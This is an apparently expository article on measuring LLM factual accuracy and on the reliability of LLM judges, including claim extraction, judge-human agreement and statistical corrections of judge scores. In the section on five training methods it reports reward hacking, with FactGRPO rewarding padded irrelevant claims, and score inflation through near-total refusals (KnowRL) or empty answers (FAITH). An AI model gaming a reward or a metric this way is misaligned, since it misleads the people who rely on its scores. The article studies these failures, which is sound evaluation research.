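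VeriScore's errors were mostly rejections of claims it should have accepted. Where the annotators agreed, it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably underestimates how much of a text the evidence supports. The untrained model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, and VeriScore accepted 12.0 of them (43%). If the audit's rates applied to all of these claims, about 17 (62%) would have had support. This is a rough estimate, because the audit deliberately balanced accepted claims with rejected ones and relevant claims with irrelevant ones.

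The relevance labels had a similar weakness. The annotators agreed with 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels. The drops in precision after filtering are therefore upper limits.

Precision depends on the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biography claims against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long responses, and their ranking changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

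*FactAlign* (2024), by contrast, found that replacing Google Search with Wikipedia made very little difference to SAFE's results. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but two sets of counts can correlate highly even when one is much higher than the other. *FactAlign* also retrieved passages from all of Wikipedia, while Amatya and colleagues used a single article per person, so a true fact about someone's career may well have appeared only on a page they didn't use.

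**The choice of judge.** Amatya and colleagues tried a second judge only on short answers. Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%. The largest differences between models remained, so changing the judge affected absolute scores more than the main comparisons. It is unknown whether the same is true for claims from long texts.

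### Five training methods against the untrained model

Amatya and colleagues did all this checking because they wanted to know whether training can make a model more factual. They tested five published methods, each with reported gains on its own benchmark:

- FLAME trains a model to prefer those of its own responses that have higher factual precision.
- FactAlign labels responses as desirable or undesirable according to their F1 from SAFE, and labels individual sentences too.
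- KnowRL gives a reward of +2 for a correct short answer, +1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer.
- FactGRPO uses a reward based mainly on $S/(1+T)$, which is close to factual precision.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds that estimate to the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with each method and compared the resulting models with the original. The table shows averages per biography, with $K = 20$, and accuracy on TruthfulQA as graded by GPT-4o.

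| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | F1 after relevance filter | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.036 | 17.0% |

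None of the methods clearly beat the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision only because its biographies averaged 3 words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. FactGRPO's F1 after filtering was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's, a gain that was statistically significant at $K = 20$ but not at $K = 23$. FactGRPO also lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA.

Scoring rules alone can produce an apparent gain. On Alpaca-Fact, FAITH's precision was 0.101 when responses without any claims counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out. For KnowRL's published model, reported accuracy, which excludes refusals, rose from 2.0% to 5.7% on 500 short factual questions, much as its developers had found. But the share of questions the model refused rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

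FactGRPO also rewards padding. The response about garden designers scored 0.93 on the reward's main term, and responses with more irrelevant claims tended to receive higher rewards. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. However, the evidence that training made padding more common is weak. Irrelevant supported claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that produced long responses.

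The comparison doesn't show that such training cannot work. The researchers trained each model only once and on smaller budgets than the original developers had used. FactGRPO received about a tenth of its published training steps. In a separate test, FactAlign's published model scored 0.730 for precision under SAFE, up from 0.675 for the model it started from. The results are stronger evidence that precision depends on how it is measured. No method that still wrote full biographies changed precision by more than 7 points, while switching from web search to a Wikipedia article changed it by about 20.

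### Claim by claim or one overall verdict

A judge could also read the whole text and give one score, which takes far less computation. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, using answers with known amounts of error. They took 100 questions people had typed into Google, each with a correct answer of a few sentences, and produced five versions of every answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase, and each later version changed more facts. In an answer about American Independence Day, the date was August 5, 1776 in the second version, and by the fifth the colonies had broken free of Spanish rule.

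Six open models gave each version an overall score from 1 to 5, using the correct answer as a reference. The claim-based methods extracted claims and compared them with the same reference, so neither approach needed a search. The researchers measured how closely the scores fell as the errors increased, where a correlation of −1 would be perfect. The overall scores had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74, and the claim-based scores between −0.82 and −0.87. With Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation was −0.74 when it gave the overall score and −0.83 when it only extracted the claims and a small specialized model compared them with the reference.

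The test favors counting claims, though. Each version has a few more altered facts than the last, so the share of correct claims falls almost automatically, while a judge limited to five whole-number scores is less able to reflect a small change. Gharsallah and colleagues also tested only real errors, not whether added text that leaves the facts unchanged could mislead either approach.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared checking an answer claim by claim with giving one overall verdict, using the same judges and equally detailed instructions for both. The better approach depended on the kind of error. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, checking claim by claim was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges.

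The order reversed on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each need several answers, where splitting a response into claims was 7 to 16 points less accurate than giving an overall verdict. Zhang removed half of the required answers from some responses, which the judge was supposed to mark as only partly supported. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of these incomplete responses when it split them into claims and 46.5% when it gave an overall verdict. Every claim in an incomplete response can be true, and checking each one does not show which answers are missing.

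Splitting the reference into claims and looking for each one in the response worked much better. GPT-4.1 then recognized 87% of the incomplete responses. But this method is strict. For example, one response about the 13th Amendment gave the date it was ratified but not the date Congress passed it, and Zhang labeled that response "supported". On a sample of 60 responses labeled by this looser standard, splitting the response did best, by one or two responses, and splitting the reference did worst.

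Recall at $K$ only counts supported claims, so it does not solve the problem of missing content. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A few more true details about her childhood would raise its recall as much as the missing explanation would.

Extraction can also introduce errors that an overall verdict avoids. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes how a model might silently correct a mistake while extracting a claim. If a text gives the wrong birth date for Lanny Flaherty and the extracted claim has the right one, the judge will mark the claim as supported and miss the error in the text. An extractor can also drop a claim or list it twice.

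Extraction is also inconsistent. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. In their audit, both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 extracted items, such as bare song titles, were not claims.

Even so, scoring individual claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for likely errors without outside evidence, by comparing each claim or sentence in a response with other responses that the same model gave to the same prompt.

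## How often judges agree with people

A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. If two annotators agree on 75% of claims, a judge that matches each of them 75% of the time does about as well as a third annotator would. The same 75% would be poor on trivia answers, where annotators rarely disagree.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured how often language model judges agree with people, but only on preferences between chat answers. Later studies have tested judges on tasks closer to checking facts.

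In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), 54 models compared answers with a reference, and three annotators did the same for every item. Two studies are about evidence. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small OpenAI model labeled claims from biographies. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) checked whether the YouTube videos cited by an AI search system supported its claims. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026), the judge graded individual facts from meeting summaries.

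Judges can also decide how a model behaved. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used judges to decide whether a chatbot's reply broke a rule, such as the one against unsolicited flattery. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked models in eight languages to write articles about false claims, and had a judge decide whether each model had complied or refused.

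The table compares these results. Percentages are raw agreement and decimals are kappa, except for the decimals from *Judging the Judges*, which are Scott's pi, a closely related measure.

| Study | Task | Judge | Items | Judge and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | Preferred chat answer | GPT-4 | 80 questions | 85% | 81% |
| *Judging the Judges*, 2024 | Trivia answer matches reference | Llama 3 70B (best of 13) | 400 questions, 9 models | about 0.88 | 0.96 |
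| Han and colleagues, *Judge's Verdict*, 2025 | Answer matches reference | Mixtral 8x22B (best of 54) | 1,994 | 0.813 | 0.801 |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025 | Video supports claim | Three judges | 203 | 80.4% to 95.0% | 87.8% (49 items) |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Claim is factual | GPT-5 nano | 200 | 76.5%, 77.0% | 73.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Reply breaks a rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
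| Same, new sample | Reply breaks a rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | 180 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Same, new sample | Reply breaks a rule | GPT-5.4 | 180 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Sood and colleagues, 2026 | Summary contains fact | Qwen2.5-72B | 257 | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Same | Transcript supports fact | Qwen2.5-72B | 213 | 0.57, 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Same | Fact was worth recording | Qwen2.5-72B | 267 | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.84 |
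| Khan and colleagues, 2026 | Model complied or refused | Llama 3.3 70B | 3,520 responses per model | 89.9% | 97% (100 items) |

In the video and compliance studies, the human figure comes from a much smaller sample than the judge's, so those rows are only rough comparisons.

### Short answers with a reference

Judges agree with people most when they compare an answer with a reference. *Judge's Verdict* tested such comparisons on items ranging from reading-comprehension questions to questions about company documents. Professionals with relevant expertise, who had to reach 80% accuracy in a trial phase, scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The best judge, an open model from 2024, agreed with these annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other.

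Han and colleagues gave the judges two tests. The first was correlation, which measures whether a judge's scores rise and fall with the annotators' scores. In the researchers' illustration, a judge that consistently scores answers 0.3 points too low still has a correlation of 0.95, but its kappa, a measure of agreement, is only 0.45. The second test therefore used kappa. A judge passed if its agreement with the annotators was no more than one standard deviation below the typical agreement among annotators. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first test and 27 passed both.

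Only five judges had a higher kappa than the annotators' average of 0.801, so it would be generous to say that half of the judges are as good as people. The standard deviation comes from just three annotators, and the number of judges that pass depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of half a standard deviation, 18 pass, and with a cutoff of about two, 33 do. A judge's size was a poor predictor of its quality. Gemma 3 27B had a kappa of 0.812, while Llama 3.1 405B, with 15 times as many parameters, had 0.790.

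The trivia answers in *Judging the Judges* should have been easier to judge, yet the best judge scored 8 points lower than people on a 100-point scale. Part of that gap arises because the study compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own vote, which makes people look more consistent than they are.

In the same study, some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still put a model's accuracy more than 10 points away from the human figure. Even the best judges were off by up to 5 points. Ranking the nine models was much easier. Checking whether an answer contained the exact text of the reference answer gave almost the same order as the human verdicts, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

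### Longer texts, finer distinctions and other languages

The meeting summaries show how much a judge's agreement with people can depend on the exact question. Sood and colleagues had the judge split summaries into facts and answer three questions: whether the new summary contains a given fact from the human-written minutes, whether the meeting transcript supports a given fact in the new summary, and whether the person who wrote the minutes thought that fact was worth recording.

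The judge was close to human agreement only on the first question. The second question requires reading a long transcript closely. Under the annotators' rules, someone saying "around 25 euros" does not support "exactly 25 euros", and a proposal does not count as a decision. But the transcript's length cannot fully explain the poor results, because the judge did about as badly on the third question, for which it needed only the minutes.

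When judging chatbot behavior, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators nearly as often overall as they agreed with each other, but the results varied widely by rule. On the rule against inventing a personal life, the judge agreed with annotators 97.5% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time. For flattery, the figures were 70% and 90%. Deciding whether praise went beyond what the user's message called for is harder than telling whether a chatbot claimed to have a body. GPT-5.4 did worst on tactics for prolonging a conversation, where it agreed with people 57.5% of the time and they agreed with each other 95% of the time. Each of these percentages is based on only 20 replies, so the large gaps are more reliable than the small ones.

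The most striking failure was on a Polish legal exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the qualifying exam for the chamber that settles disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on a practice case. The official committee and GPT-4o both marked the three judgments. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

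| Author of the text | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 11B, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50 out of 100, so the committee failed all three texts, while GPT-4o would have passed them. GPT-4o also barely distinguished the worst text from the others. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every text zero and GPT-4o gave every text 28 points, although the faults in the texts included citations of articles that do not exist. Their scores were much closer on language and style, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 points out of 10 and GPT-4o gave each text 8.

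Three texts and one older judge are little evidence for a general rule, and the committee knew that AI had written the texts, which may have made it harsher. Still, a difference of 77 points on the weakest text is too large to attribute to the committee's mood. The result also shows a limit to what a reference can do. The best judge in the solar cell study made almost no mistakes when it had a computed figure to compare against, but a correct legal analysis does not list every way a long argument can go wrong.

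In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, the judge's agreement with native speakers was above 85% in most languages but notably lower and more variable in Igbo, which is spoken in Nigeria. The judge only had to tell whether a model had complied or refused, which required no facts about the world, so deciding whether an Igbo text is true would presumably be harder. Only one native speaker labeled the responses in each language, so Khan and colleagues could not compare how often the judge erred in Igbo with how often two Igbo speakers would disagree.

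### Strict and lenient judges

When a judge disagrees with people, its errors often lean in one direction. Sood and colleagues looked only at facts that both annotators had labeled the same way. The judge disagreed with the shared label 93 times, and in 84 of those cases it accepted something the annotators had rejected. Wrongful acceptances made up 87%, 90% or 94% of the disagreements, depending on the question. The researchers therefore treat this judge's scores as upper limits.

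Other judges were too strict, including the fire-safety judge. Most of VeriScore's errors were claims it wrongly rejected. In *Judging the Judges*, the judges that agreed best with people wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted, although the study also reports that judges tend to be lenient when unsure.

Different judges can lean in opposite directions on the same material. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave three judges identical instructions and the same transcripts. In the sample labeled by one annotator, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator considered supported, often on the grounds that they overstated their source. Grok 4.1 Fast missed 14 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 6 supported ones. Across the full set of 11,943 pairs of claims and videos, the estimated share of the search system's claims that were unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending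 on how strict the judge was.

A lenient judge can compare systems fairly only if it is equally lenient to all of them. Sood and colleagues defend their own results with the common argument that a judge's leniency does no harm in a comparison because it applies to every system. But Huang and colleagues rescored the same replies from 26 chatbots with different judges and found that leniency varied by chatbot. GPT-5.4 reported more broken rules than Claude Opus 4.6 for every chatbot, but the difference ranged from 2.1 to 12.8 points.

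The judges still ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 between any two judges. But the chatbots were far apart. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the best broke the rules in about 14% of checks and the worst in about 68%. A ten-point shift has little effect on the ranking over such a range, though it could easily reverse the order of two chatbots five points apart.

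### Why matching people is not the same as being right

GPT-5 nano agreed with each of two graduate students more often than the students agreed with each other. This sounds paradoxical, but it can happen when people make independent mistakes. Suppose each student labels 84% of the claims correctly. They give the same label when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on

$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

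of the claims, which is what Chen and colleagues observed. A judge that is right 89% of the time would agree with each student on

$$0.89 \times 0.84 + 0.11 \times 0.16 \approx 0.765$$

of them, which is also what they observed. On this reading, the judge is more accurate than either student.

This reading assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they may well not be, since a claim that is hard for one reader is often hard for another. If the judge were right only 84% of the time, like the students, it would make 16 mistakes in 100 claims and share two or three of them with any one student by chance. If it shared about four, it would reach the observed 76.5% agreement while being no more accurate than the students. The judge's agreement also differs from the students' by only seven or eight claims out of 200, which could be due to luck alone.

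Whenever a judge and an annotator make the same mistake, it counts as agreement and raises the judge's score. A flawed reference can cause such shared mistakes, as with the incomplete lists that Feng and colleagues studied. If the annotator and the judge both follow such a list, they will agree perfectly and both be wrong. *Judge's Verdict* has the same weakness, since it measures how well judges and people agree on whether an answer matches the reference, even if the reference is wrong. The solar cell study largely avoids this problem by using computed answers.

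People can also be misled by confident, polished writing. Karp and colleagues report that the AI-written judgments at first seemed legally sound to the exam committee, which found the flaws only on closer reading. The committee members were experienced adjudicators marking three texts. An annotator with less expertise and hundreds of claims to label may never read that closely, and a model misled by the same polish will then score well on agreement with people.

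Experts also make plain mistakes, or at least the records of their feedback contain them. According to the published account, the committee criticized Claude's text for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1's for naming several instead of one. Both texts were about the same case, so at least one of these criticisms must be wrong. Either the committee made the error or Karp and colleagues introduced it when they wrote up the feedback.

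The choice of annotator can change how good a judge appears. In the first sample from Huang and colleagues, two people labeled the same 30 replies. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the judge, had a kappa of 0.77 with one person and 0.43 with the other.

When annotators can see the evidence and have enough time and a clear rule, the labels they agree on are usually the best standard available. But a judge's high agreement with human labels cannot be stronger evidence of truth than the labels themselves.

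### Why a repeatable judge can still be wrong

A judge is reliable, in the statistical sense, if it gives the same verdict when asked again. It is valid if the verdict measures what it is supposed to measure. A program that marks every answer correct is perfectly reliable but not valid, because its false acceptance rate is 100%. Norman and colleagues' *Reliability without Validity* takes its title from this distinction.

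A model judge can easily be made consistent, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick the most probable token each time, so the same input nearly always leads to the same verdict. If GPT-4o had marked the Polish exam ten times and given the weakest text 85 points every time, its marks would have been consistent but still far above the committee's 8. Repeating a judgment averages out only the errors that vary from run to run, so it does not remove a steady tendency to accept plausible claims.

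Agreement between different judges is somewhat better evidence, but it has a similar weakness. In the video study, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed on more than 96% of claims. But most claims were supported, and two judges that each accepted a random 95% of all claims would agree on about 90%. The two judges differed on the rare unsupported claims, which are the ones that matter. Of the 46 that the second annotator identified, Gemini missed none and Grok missed 7.

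A judge can give the same verdicts every time under one set of instructions, yet give different verdicts under another set that means the same thing to a human reader. The judges in *Judging the Judges* were sensitive to the length and quality of their instructions. Many also sometimes misjudged an answer identical to the reference, an error that no reasonable reading of the instructions could explain.

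Instructions can also suit one judge better than another. Huang and colleagues revised the wording of their rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own understanding of each rule, then gave the same wording to GPT-5.4. For the rule against prolonging conversations, Claude found violations in 49.3% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 79.3%. Some of GPT-5.4's poor agreement with people may therefore come from using instructions tuned to Claude. Wording tuned to GPT-5.4 might have reduced the gap, but the researchers did not test this.

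*Judge's Verdict* runs every judge twice, swapping the order of the reference and the answer, and averages the scores. This reduces the judges' sensitivity to the order of the texts, but not to other changes in wording.

An agreement figure applies only to the judge and instructions that were tested. Sood and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators by showing it one fact at a time, because the annotators had worked that way. But the scores they report for the summaries come from the same model grading facts in batches. The two methods may well give similar results, but the comparison with annotators tested only the first.

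### Where a judge can replace an annotator

The best argument for replacing annotators is that they are slow and expensive and disagree with each other, so a judge only has to be about as good as the person it replaces. The best models in *Judge's Verdict* meet that standard when matching answers to a reference, and Claude Opus 4.6 meets it when judging plain features of a reply, such as whether a chatbot claims to have a personal history. Judges also make much larger studies possible. Khan and colleagues examined 669,280 responses covering 195 countries, far more than their native speakers could have labeled by hand.

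Language models may also agree closely with people on narrow factual questions about long documents. In the Polish study, GPT-4.1 answered yes-or-no questions about formal requirements in 101 real cases, such as whether a party had notified the public body, with an average accuracy of 98.6%. GPT-4o was much less reliable at judging whether a legal argument was sound.

The best argument against replacing human annotators with a model judge is that the judge's errors tend to go in the same direction. When several annotators have different biases, their errors partly cancel out. If one judge labels everything, its biases affect every item, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more precise. The meeting summaries are the clearest evidence for this argument, because both annotators repeatedly rejected facts that the judge accepted. The results for the legal exam also support it,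 as do those for flattery and other questions of degree. For languages such as Igbo, the weaker agreement on an easy task is reason enough to keep native speakers involved.

On current evidence, a judge can replace a second or third annotator on short answers with a sound reference, but it should not be used alone on long expert texts. For tasks between these cases, it is sensible to have at least two people label a sample from the actual task, including enough items that the judge accepted. In the meeting summaries, checking only the facts the judge rejected would have missed about nine in ten of its clear errors.

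## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

When people have measured a judge's error rates, simple arithmetic can remove the effect of those errors from an average score. The share of answers that a judge marks correct has two parts: the correct answers it accepted and the wrong answers it failed to reject. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $p$ the share the judge marks correct, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate. Then

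$$p = \theta(1 - r) + (1 - \theta)a$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p - a}{1 - r - a}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, where a test misses some cases of a disease and raises some false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the two error rates from a sample of answers that people have labeled and add a confidence interval that allows for the sample's limited size.

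In a test of the method, a simulated judge accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. Such a judge overstates accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is higher. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. For most true accuracies, an interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value.

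### Two corrections from the solar cell study

In the study by Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 marked 23.0% of the answers correct when it saw only the question and the answer. Its false acceptance rate was 11.1% and its false rejection rate 30.7%, so the correction gives

$$\frac{0.230 - 0.111}{1 - 0.307 - 0.111} = \frac{0.119}{0.582} \approx 0.204$$

or 20.4%, which is the true figure. This shows that the algebra works, but little else. The error rates came from the same answers as the score, so the formula had to return the right result. In practice, the error rates come from a labeled sample and the score from other answers.

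The correction can then make a score less accurate, as it does for the system that queried a database. The judge marked 66.4% of that system's answers correct, when the true figure was 52.6%. With the same pooled error rates, the corrected figure is (0.664 − 0.111) / 0.582, or 95%. The raw score was 14 points too high, and the corrected score was 42 points too high.

The pooled rates didn't fit this system. The judge accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers, and the published figures imply that it rejected only about 16% of its correct ones. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the resulting error. If $a'$ and $r'$ are the judge's real error rates on the new text, the corrected score is too high by

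$$\frac{(1 - \theta)(a' - a) - \theta(r' - r)}{1 - r - a}$$

For the database system, the extra wrong answers the judge accepted add 17 points to the numerator, and the extra correct answers it accepted add 8. Dividing by 0.582 turns these 25 points into 42.

The correction works if it uses the system's own error rates. When the judge could also see the queries and their results, those rates (26.0% false acceptance and 24.2% false rejection) correct the reported score of 52.2% to the true 52.6%. The pooled rates for the same condition would have raised the reported score to 75%.

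### Why error rates don't carry over

Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. Under that assumption, the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes. But the assumption fails if one system's wrong answers are more convincing than another's.

Better systems may well make more convincing mistakes. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied 35 public submissions by coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. Software tests established which of their fixes worked. Three judges accepted failed fixes more often when the agent was more capable, even on the same task. A follow-up with a different agent framework found the same pattern, but neither comparison can establish the cause.

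Li then compared successive versions of agents, using the judge's error rates on the old version to correct the new version's score. This raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Raw verdicts from an imperfect judge usually shrink the difference between two versions. The correction reverses the shrinkage, but it also magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two versions. When the versions are nearly equal, there is little shrinkage to reverse, so the correction adds more error than it removes.

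A single pair of error rates may not fit even one system's outputs. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of task records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. An agent that works in many small steps would therefore look worse than it is. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a correction based on a full set of items adjusted scores too much on subsets easier than the full set.

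Ameur and colleagues tested the standard correction on their own partly simulated benchmark of four agents, using the best possible error rates for the labeled sample. Even so, the corrected scores never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts, and the largest average error for any agent was 24.5 points. When people labeled randomly chosen outputs from every agent, that error stayed below 0.3 points. The safest practice is therefore to label a random sample from each system and each kind of text.

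### Uncertainty and the denominator

The denominator, $1 - r - a$, measures how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts both equally often, which makes correction impossible. As the denominator shrinks, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

Suppose the judge has graded so many answers that only the human labels limit precision. With $m_0$ labeled wrong answers and $m_1$ labeled correct ones, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives an approximate standard error of

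$$\frac{1}{1 - r - a}\sqrt{(1 - \theta)^2\,\frac{a(1 - a)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{r(1 - r)}{m_1}}$$

The solar cell answers show how much the margin can vary between judges, even with 100 labels of each kind. Without a reference, Opus 5.5 has a denominator of 0.582 and a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of wrong answers and rejected 41.1% of correct ones, so its denominator is only 0.132. Its margin is about 61 points, so the corrected accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to about 80%.

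Small labeled samples cause similar trouble. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labeled items for each of two set-ups, and the interval for the corrected difference between them ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. The correction can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible, because the numerator is negative whenever the observed rate is below the estimated false acceptance rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog. Only three of the labeled film recommendations were missing from the catalog, and three of the four corrected rates for films were negative.

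A score can't be corrected if the judge misses every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one such batch of conversations from a live transaction system. The judge reported no defects and the correction formula estimated none, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

Human labels also contain mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that these mistakes distort the judge's estimated error rates. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty unless someone has measured the annotators' error rates.

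### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, avoids the denominator. People label a random sample of the answers, the judge grades everything, and the sample shows how far the judge's average is from the human one. An adjustable version uses

$$\hat{\theta} = h + \lambda(p - p_s)$$

Here $h$ is the share of the sample that people marked correct, $p_s$ is the share of the same sample that the judge marked correct, and $p$ is the share of the remaining answers that the judge marked correct. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge's marks count.

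Suppose people mark 50% of 200 sampled answers correct, while the judge marks 58% of the sample and 60% of the other answers correct. By the judge's verdicts, the sample was slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate should be a little above 50%. It is 52% if $\lambda$ is 1 and 51% if $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the judge is useless, the best $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

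Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the two approaches on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. As the labeled sample, they used 10% of the votes, about 41 to 49 per pair of models. The standard correction gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so they barely narrowed the range of possible values. The adjustable method gave widths of 0.27 to 0.30. But the usual formula gives widths of about 0.24 to 0.26 from that many human votes alone, so judges this weak seem to have added little or nothing.

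Prediction-powered inference requires a labeled sample that represents the answers being scored, so a new system normally needs new labels. The standard correction needs less labeling because it can reuse old error rates, but this is risky because those rates may not hold for the new system.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared both methods on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma's lead, with Mistral Large as the judge.

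| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Standard correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Standard correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, adjustable weight | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing error rates between the models made a wrong result look even more certain. Using separate rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only the prediction-powered method put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead so much that its interval missed the true value. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones, so the denominator for Gemma was only 0.09. Fiedler recommends measuring the denominator separately for each model and drawing a weaker conclusion when the denominator is low or differs between models.

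### The limit of half the labels

However many verdicts a judge gives, they can replace only some of the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that the number of labels is effectively multiplied by at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The result covers yes-or-no verdicts, randomly chosen labels and any method whose estimates are right on average.

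They then consider a judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. In that case $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5, so the multiplier can't exceed 2. A team that needs 1,000 human labels without the judge will still need at least 500 with it.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge gives 90 correct verdicts. If the judge's ten errors are split evenly between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, it rejects five wrong answers and five correct ones, so only half of its rejections are right. Here $\rho^2$ is about 0.20, and using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by about 20%.

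The gains in Dorner and colleagues' experiments were also usually below the limit. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities increased the gain somewhat, but it stayed below a factor of two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

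The limit doesn't apply if the judge is more accurate than the model, as it may be when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Even then, the reduction in labels needed can be modest. Without a reference, Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict on 84.9% of the solar cell answers, while only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Its published error rates imply a $\rho^2$ of 0.31, so using it as the judge would reduce the number of labels needed by about 31%.

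Comparing two versions of a system is often even harder, because the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves few differences for the judge to detect. In Li's study, adding a judge to 80 labeled tasks narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%.

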